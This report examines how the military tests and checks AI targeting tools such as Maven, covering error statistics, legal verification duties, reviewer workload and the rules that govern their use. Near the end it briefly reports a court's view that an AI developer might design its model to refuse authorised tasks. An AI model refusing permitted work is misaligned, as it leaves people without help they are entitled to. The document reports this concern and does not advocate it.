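The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes them, based on interviews and a visit to a development exercise in June 2023. Soldiers practised the whole process of finding, identifying, ranking and firing at targets. They began with basic simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets.

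Developers worked in 90-day cycles that matched the exercises, so each new version soon reached real users. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme sometimes gave several of them the same task to see whose approach worked best. It also hired MORSE Corporation to set up continuous testing. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and asked what frustrated them.

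Under this arrangement, soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and developers then improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Trained users should do this, but it works only for errors they can see. A soldier can spot a false detection, such as a yellow box around a cloud, but not a hidden launcher that the algorithm has missed.

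General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged the team by how efficiently it could target. Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. In a targeting cell of about 20 people, the size the corps used, each decision would get 1.2 minutes of one person's time.

Probasco gives no accuracy figures and explains that details of a system in use weren't appropriate to publish. Her account is good evidence that the corps built a fast and useful system by listening to its users, but it doesn't show how often the nominations were right.

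### What 300 correct answers prove

Suppose testers check 300 target nominations and find no errors. If the real error rate were 1% and the trials were independent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the system nominated 5,000 targets a day, the number Maven can reportedly process, a 1% error rate would mean 50 errors a day.

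The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials without an error | Upper limit on error rate (95% confidence) | Errors a day at that limit, among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 |

A single error in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 80 errors a day. Someone must also independently establish the right answer for each trial, so 15,000 trials would be very expensive.

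The calculation fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 300 nominations come from pictures of only ten vehicles, each photographed 30 times, and the model gets a vehicle right in every picture or in none. The testers then have only ten independent trials, and the error rate could be as high as 26%. Video frames from one flight cause the same problem because they share light, background and camera.

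The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the true error rate in those conditions is 1%, but the enemy then puts out new decoys. If a fifth of the nominations now come from areas with these decoys, and 10% of those nominations are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, or 140 errors a day. More trials in the old conditions would not have revealed this increase.

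### Why war gives poor feedback

A strike often destroys the evidence that would show whether it hit the right thing. A burnt-out lorry may have carried rockets or flour, and the attackers may never get close enough to find out. Analysts then have to judge from overhead images, and if the target was listed as a launcher, they may interpret the wreckage as one. Probasco notes that Maven can store damage assessments and supports the work from nominating a target to examining the damage. Using one system throughout is convenient, but it may also show the original label to the person checking it.

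Suppose 20 of 100 strikes hit the wrong thing and damage analysts recognise only five of these mistakes. The records will show 95% accuracy when the real figure is 80%.

Missed targets are even harder to count. A launcher that nobody detected isn't recorded unless it fires or someone finds it later, so a force can't calculate recall from its strikes. It also learns little about the nominations its officers rejected, because nobody attacks or revisits those places. Outsiders sometimes expose a mistake, as journalists did after the strike on the Minab school, but the mistakes that attract reporters aren't a random sample.

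### Checking a system in use

Random audits can measure the error rate without relying on strike records. Each day, a separate team could pick 100 nominations at random and check them against other evidence, without seeing the system's labels. If 2% of nominations are usually wrong and the team recognises every error, it will find about two a day. If it raises the alarm whenever it finds six or more, it will raise a false alarm about once every two months. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the team would have a 94% chance of raising the alarm on the first day.

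At half an hour per check, this would take 50 hours of work a day. The team would also need to examine some rejected candidates and some areas where the system found nothing, because auditing only the nominations can't find false negatives.

Logs help testers work out why errors happen. A useful log would record the input, the model version, the score, what appeared on the screen, how long it was viewed and what the officer decided. The version matters because a model that developers update every 90 days may have changed several times since its last full test. Probasco and colleagues recommend that units routinely keep such data and share it with specialists who can evaluate the system.

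In shadow running, a new model processes live data while the staff work without seeing its output. Testers can compare its answers with the staff's decisions in current conditions, without putting anyone at risk. When the two disagree, testers still have to investigate which was right. They also have to check some cases of agreement, because the model and the staff may have made the same mistake. Shadow running also can't show how the staff would have reacted to the output.

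Testers can sometimes compare what the system displayed with evidence that arrives later, such as a captured position, a prisoner's description of a decoy, or a clearer satellite image. But captured positions may differ from those the enemy still holds, so an error rate based on the captured ones may not apply to the others.

### What official testers have published

No independent accuracy figures for the current Maven system appear to be public. The table of contents of DOT&E's annual report, published in March 2026, lists no chapter on Maven. The office oversees programmes that are very expensive, attract a lot of interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provide a critical combat capability, so Maven seems a natural candidate for oversight. Some of the office's assessments are classified, so unpublished tests of Maven may exist. Even a good test of Maven's targeting tools would not cover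 its newer uses, such as budgeting.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined the Maven team's contracts in 2022. According to Probasco, the inspector general found that the team had managed them successfully and urged it to document its methods more thoroughly. The review did not assess whether the software could recognise objects such as tanks.

A more recent audit covered Advana, a data platform run by the Pentagon's digital and AI office, which Feinberg's order also put in charge of Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reports that the office had "limited assurance" that data reaching Advana were accurate and complete. The office had connected 78 of 387 source systems without data-sharing agreements, and it disagreed with 10 of the auditors' 12 recommendations. The outdated record of the Minab school shows why someone should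 also check whether Maven's data are accurate and complete, although the Advana audit isn't evidence about them.

Meanwhile, DOT&E, the office best placed to test Maven independently, has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report's staffing data add up to 89 authorised positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126.

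The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those dropped had completed their tests and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies. Remaining staff told GAO they were responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields.

Hegseth argued that the cuts would remove "bureaucratic overhead" and save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults, but Military Times notes that GAO described a risk, not a confirmed case.

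Restoring the jobs wouldn't solve everything, because official testing is too slow for software that changes fast. DOT&E's assessment of American cyber programmes found that the services' test agencies couldn't keep up with constant updates, so the services "continue to field multiple capabilities with insufficient testing". GAO has recommended repeated rounds of testing and continuing advice from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy and partly with five. Scarlet Dragon already had repeated tests and plenty of advice from users, but no independent tester has published the results.

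### Questions and safeguards for commanders

Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data and the people who use it. Questions about scope cover which tasks the system is and isn't for, and where testers have tried it. Questions about data cover how the developers collected it, how often they update it, and whether it supports the system's conclusions. It may not if, for example, one busy sensor floods the system with reports from a single area while units with poor radios report very little. Questions about people cover whether operators understand the output and how well they and the software perform together.

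Their five proposals concern people and organisations rather than software. Commanders would set criteria for when and where units may use a system, much as they already tighten or loosen the rules for using weapons. Operators would qualify through study and practice, and those whose systems support lethal decisions might also have to pass an exam. Whole units would need repeated certification, because conditions change and a skilled operator can't make up for a headquarters that leaves no time for checks.

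Each unit would also have an AI safety officer to record incidents, advise operators and pass on new information. A later version of the framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls this person a "Responsible AI Officer". Probasco and colleagues want armed forces to publish at least some of these records so that other armed forces and civilian users can avoid the same mistakes.

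These are sensible ideas borrowed from existing military safety programmes, but Probasco and colleagues didn't test whether they reduce errors. The criteria would need numbers to be much use. An order to stop using a system "if performance declines" leaves room for argument, which a fixed limit, such as six errors in 100 at an audit, would remove. The proposals would also let a unit's commander qualify operators. A commander who is short of operators has a reason to pass them, so an outside examiner would be safer.

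### The cost of waiting

Soldiers may die while a useful system is still being tested. Hegseth made a version of this argument in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was willing to accept more problems in developing and buying weapons to reduce the danger to troops who would otherwise fight without them.

Whether he is right depends on the system. Suppose a new system would save ten lives a month, so delaying it for a six-month test would lose 60 lives. Suppose also that it might have a hidden flaw that would kill 500 people before anyone discovered it, and that the test would find the flaw. If the chance of such a flaw were 20%, the test would save 100 lives on average and be worth the delay. If the chance were 5%, it would save only 25, and fielding the system at once would be better. At 12%, the test would save 60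 lives on average, the same number lost to the delay.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance. The calculation also weights all deaths equally, although delay may kill a force's own soldiers while a flaw may kill foreign civilians. People who want to field a system quickly may also underestimate the chance of a flaw, especially if few testers are left to contradict them.

A force can use a system for some tasks while still testing it for others. It could use a new detector immediately to decide where drones should look, but only record its target nominations until testers had checked enough of them. The case for fielding a system quickly is strongest for something like missile warning, because a false alarm sends troops to a shelter for a few minutes, while having no warning could kill them.

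## What people must check before acting

A well-tested system can still be wrong about a particular target, and its average score doesn't show which outputs are wrong. To find the mistakes, someone has to compare each output with other evidence before acting on it. The law of armed conflict requires such a check before an attack.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the clearest text on what people must check before an attack. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

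They must also judge proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats these duties as customary law, which binds every state.

States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A platoon under fire may have only binoculars, while a headquarters planning tomorrow's strikes has satellites, analysts and a night to use them. However, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that deliberately shortening the time for verification doesn't excuse a force's failure to take precautions.

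A detector's confidence score applies only to its label, and a correct label doesn't settle whether an attack is lawful. For example, a detector may correctly label a vehicle "army lorry" with a score of 0.95, but the law protects the lorry if it is carrying wounded soldiers to a hospital. A building's legal status also depends on its use at the time of the attack, so a house that soldiers occupied on Monday may be protected again by Thursday if they have left and a family has moved back in.

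A target's score doesn't account for nearby civilians. Other software can estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but somebody still has to decide whether, for example, four expected deaths are excessive for what the attack would achieve. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines that standard for commanders who use decision-support software.

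The treaty also gives no probability at which a target becomes lawful. It requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, without specifying how much doubt. A commander who sets a threshold of 95% has made a policy choice, and meeting the threshold doesn't prove that the staff did everything feasible to verify the target.

In observations published with its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC accepts that commanders may consider software's output. But it insists that people must make the legal determinations, and says that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to be enough. The people who plan, approve and carry out an attack remain responsible for it.

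Holland Michel also warns that software can merge several analyses into one recommendation. An officer may see only "enemy tank, threat to convoy, strike with artillery" and two buttons. An officer who approves this accepts the identification, the threat assessment and the choice of weapon all at once. To check the recommendation properly, the officer must be able to accept the identification but reject the strike.

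### How AI can help with the duty

The legal case for using AI is that commanders have to consider information from all available sources, and no staff can read everything a large force collects. Software could find a clinic's address in an old report that nobody had time to open. If such a search takes seconds, it is arguably feasible, and a force that owns the software but doesn't run it may be failing in its legal duty.

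Some targeting experts want automated help checking targets. One possibility, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, is to automatically compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Online maps labeled the Minab school as a school.

False alarms from such a check would be manageable. If it wrongly flagged 2% of 5,000 nominations, reviewers would have 100 extra cases, or about 33 hours of work at 20 minutes each. An enemy could label a barracks as a hospital, so a flag should lead to a closer look, not an automatic veto. An unflagged site could still be a clinic or home, since many aren't on any public map.

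The argument is much stronger for software that raises doubts than for software that removes them, because mistaken reassurance can kill people, while a mistaken doubt usually just takes up some staff time. Holland Michel cites estimates that finding and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours. A force could use the saved hours for checking, but the software doesn't require it to.

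### A procedure for checking one target

Suppose software flags a warehouse as a rocket store, with a score of 0.9. Before seeing the label or the score, the reviewer should look at the location and images and record her own judgement, such as "warehouse, use unknown, perhaps 40% military". If her judgement differs widely from the software's output, she has a reason to investigate.

The evidence for this step is only indirect, such as the earlier meal-planning experiment, in which making people think harder reduced excessive trust. A reviewer also knows that the software selected the location for some reason, and mixing in a few locations it didn't select would make that a weaker clue.

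Next, she opens the original image, intercept or report and finds the date someone last observed the building. A symbol on a map or a recent edit to a database doesn't count as an observation. The evidence for this step comes from disasters, including Minab and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They show that skipping the step can kill people, but they don't show what share of mistakes it would catch.

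She then looks for independent evidence, ideally evidence that would have been different if the label were wrong. A second photograph of the warehouse roof adds little, because a rocket store and a furniture store may have the same roof. A report on what lorries unload there would help much more. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can cross-check an output against another source. The support for this step is mainly mathematical: a copy of an alert adds no evidence for a target.

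A nomination may list only the evidence for attacking, so the reviewer also has to look for signs of civilian use, such as play areas, public entrances, washing lines, a website or a business listing. Guns at a site don't prove that it is military, since police officers carry them too.

The time an image was taken affects how much it reveals about a building. If a school has children outside or arriving for 30 of the 168 hours in a week, an image from a random moment has an 82% chance of showing none. Suppose the reviewer thinks a building is equally likely to be a school or a barracks, and that children never appear at a barracks. One image without children lowers the chance that it is a school only from 50% to about 45%, which is 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 1). An image from a school-day morning would be far more informative, as would a painted playground, which is visible at weekends too.

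Waiting for a better image is an established practice. The ICRC, citing US Army guidance from 2016, describes "tactical patience" as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. This lesson from military experience is useful, but a commander can't use it to work out how many lives an extra hour of watching saves.

Before recommending the strike, the reviewer writes down what would change the decision. She might specify that the attack must stop if civilians enter the warehouse, if the latest image is more than 24 hours old, or if the second source withdraws its report. Someone then has to watch for those conditions until the weapon is launched, and afterwards if it can still be diverted. Neither Holbrook's experiments nor Horowitz and Kahn's tested this step. It should work because people find it harder to explain away a warning sign if they have already agreed on what it means.

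Finally, the person checking an output needs the power to refuse it. The ICRC says users must have the practical ability to disregard an output, which takes enough time and superiors who won't punish the delay. It also helps if no attack goes ahead until someone has finished the check. The evidence again comes from accounts of real operations, including one of an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

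A low refusal rate might mean that reviewers approve everything, or that the nominations are very good. A headquarters can find out which by planting nominations it knows to be false, with a safeguard to remove them before anyone can attack. Approval is some evidence that a nomination is correct if reviewers reject 18 of 20 fakes, but very little if they reject only six. The headquarters could test the whole procedure the same way, with half of a group of trained reviewers following these steps and the other half following their usual routine. It should also count the genuine targets each half rejects, because a very suspicious reviewer would catch every fake.

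### How many reviewers this takes

If checking a nominated target takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 333 hours, which is a day's work for 42 people on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours. The 20-minute figure is an assumption, and a difficult building could take days.

| Time for each nomination | 1,000 nominations | 5,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|
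| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours (1 person) | 28 hours (4 people) |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours (5 people) | 167 hours (21 people) |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours (42 people) | 1,667 hours (209 people) |

These totals leave out breaks and meetings, and a second reviewer for every target would double them. A cell of 20 people, the size that an Army corps used with Maven, has 160 working hours in a shift. If it received 5,000 nominations, it would have less than two minutes for each, even if its members did nothing else.

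A quick first look would reduce the work. If reviewers spend two minutes on each of the 5,000 targets and set aside 70% as weak, duplicated or unimportant, they can give the remaining 1,500 the full 20 minutes. The total is 667 hours, or 84 people instead of 209. This is safe only if reviewers can reject or postpone a target after the quick look but never approve one.

A force also needs to verify only the targets it intends to attack. The United States struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Spending twenty minutes verifying each one would have taken about 114 hours a day, or the work of 15 people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the rescue of a two-person American aircrew in the same war involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Rescue crews can't do the work of trained analysts, but a force with those resources would struggle to argue that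 it couldn't provide 15 reviewers.

The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have needed at least 42. However, many of those targets were fixed sites that staff could have checked over the preceding weeks, so on the day they would only have had to look for recent changes.

### Matching the check to the decision

How much checking an AI output needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long the staff can wait. Most military advice doesn't concern strikes, and a staff that spent 20 minutes checking every fuel delivery would have no time left to check targets.

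| Decision | Can people reverse it? | Likely harm from a mistake | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule fuel deliveries | Usually | Delay, or a stranded unit | Check totals and any unit close to running out |
| Choose a convoy route | Until the convoy leaves | Ambush or a collapsed bridge | Confirm bridge limits and recent reports of mines |
| Detain someone | Partly | Wrongful loss of liberty | Examine the evidence, then review it regularly |
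| Strike a moving vehicle | No | Civilian deaths | Find independent evidence, look for civilians, hold fire if in doubt |
| Strike a fixed building | No | Civilian deaths | Complete the whole procedure, with a second reviewer |
| Escalate a crisis | Rarely | A wider war | Confirm the enemy's action separately and hear the case for restraint |

People should check information to the standard its final use requires. The label "warehouse" may be good enough for planning a route around a building. If another officer later uses that label to justify bombing the building, someone needs to check the label again. CSET also recommends that commanders prepare their forces to change a system's settings as conditions and the acceptable risk change.

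A simple calculation can help a staff decide which targets to check first. Suppose a target nominated as a launcher has a 10% chance of being misidentified, and a 20-minute check would catch 80% of such mistakes. A real launcher has a 25% chance of driving away during the check. Checking prevents a wrong strike in 8% of cases (0.10 × 0.80) and loses a real launcher in 22.5% (0.90 × 0.25). The check is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 2.8 times as bad as losing a launcher.

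A depot can't move, so checking it takes only staff time. The calculation is useful for assigning reviewers, but it doesn't replace the legal duty to check, which applies even when a target is about to escape.

Advice to escalate needs a different check, because it may not concern a physical object that can be photographed. If a language model recommends a strike on the grounds that the enemy is preparing to attack, the staff should first confirm the preparations through intelligence the model didn't use. They should then consider what else could explain the preparations, such as an exercise, and whether they could protect their own forces without forcing the enemy to react. The ICRC notes that time pressure matters at this level too, because how leaders respond to machine-generated analysis could avoid or escalate a conflict.

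### When there are only seconds

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds, which is too little time to trace sources and compare photographs. The defenders can still sound a siren, send people to shelter and start jamming without verifying anything, because a false alarm does little harm.

Firing an interceptor is more dangerous because the missile might hit an airliner or a friendly jet. People therefore have to do most of the checking before the attack. They can decide which area the system protects, learn which civilian and friendly flights will cross it, and limit automatic fire to objects with certain speeds and courses. For example, a rule might allow automatic fire only at objects approaching the base at more than 600 metres a second. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second, so it couldn't meet that condition, but a fast fighter might.

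A slow attack drone is harder to tell from a light aircraft by speed alone. But at 50 metres a second, it takes 100 seconds to cover five kilometres, long enough for an operator to look at a camera or call a control tower. How much a person checks should depend on the time available, so a crew shouldn't use its fastest mode against every threat. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show why someone should also review these settings regularly.

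The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* exempts some defensive weapons from its special senior-level review. The exemption covers weapons that an operator supervises and that fire at objects such as missiles to stop urgent or overwhelming attacks on bases or crewed vehicles.

Defenders can't change how long they have before a missile arrives, but that doesn't justify a 20-second review of a building that has stood in the same place for years. A commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day has usually chosen that deadline.

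### Which rules cover decision support

The law of armed conflict covers both autonomous weapons and software that only advises. The ICRC states that this law applies to every means and method of warfare, including those that use AI. Most of the newer rules either cover only weapons or are too general to help an officer decide what to check.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons says that commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the directive's exclusions include systems that the Pentagon doesn't consider weapons.

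*Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons. But the definition it proposes is for software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program that only recommends a target might not be covered, even though the paper elsewhere suggests covering anything whose actions can lead to a kill.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

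Other parts of the memorandum matter more for decision support. They require national security agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable, hold commanders accountable for meeting their obligations, and order a general policy on AI in national security systems. The memorandum itself doesn't specify how an officer should check an output.

American targeting doctrine covers advisory software. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, and Bloomberg later reviewed the text. According to NDTV, it warns against over-reliance on AI and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war, but also anticipates systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions.

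The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which cover both weapons and advisory tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a 2026 GAO survey of officials on ten AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

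Some of those projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. Still, the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised jobs by February. The director of the GAO review pointed out that the memo isn't a formal instruction.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and would require designs that keep them ultimately responsible for the use of force. Unless Congress or the Pentagon defines "appropriate", an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target could claim to have met the standard.

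NATO and British principles cover defence AI in general. NATO's 2021 strategy commits members to lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Traceability is especially useful to a reviewer, who can't inspect an original source if nobody recorded it. Britain's 2022 policy requires that humans be responsible for AI-enabled systems and that the people who use them understand them adequately. Neither text sets a minimum review time or a minimum number of independent sources.

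China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for human control of weapon systems and the ability to halt them at any time. It also contains general principles about ethics and safety, but no procedure for checking AI advice. In November 2024, the Chinese and American presidents agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That rules out leaving the final decision to a machine, but a president could still rely on a mistaken warning from one.

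Debate at the United Nations has centred on autonomous weapons for about a decade, according to a submission published by the Asser Institute. The General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in December 2024, when it asked the secretary-general in resolution 79/239 to collect views on the subject. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* was one response. The resolution created no binding duty to check advice from software.

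| Rule | Covers autonomous weapons? | Covers advisory software? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes | Yes | Binding law |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Generally no | Pentagon policy |
| US targeting doctrine | Yes | Yes | Military guidance |
| US responsible-AI memo | Yes | Yes | Internal guidance |
| NATO and British principles | Yes | Yes | Policy commitments |
| China's position paper | Yes | In general terms | Stated position |
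| UN resolution 79/239 | In general terms | In general terms | Non-binding |

A software company can also try to limit how the military uses its products. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a designation, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. A judge in California had ruled against the Pentagon in a separate case that summer.

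The developer may know better than the buyer where its model fails, which is an argument for letting it restrict risky uses. The arguments against are that officers need to know a tool will work during an operation, and that voters can't remove a company's executives. The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. But the dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and American forces were already using Claude for advice in the war with Iran. Commanders were still responsible for setting the checks on that use.
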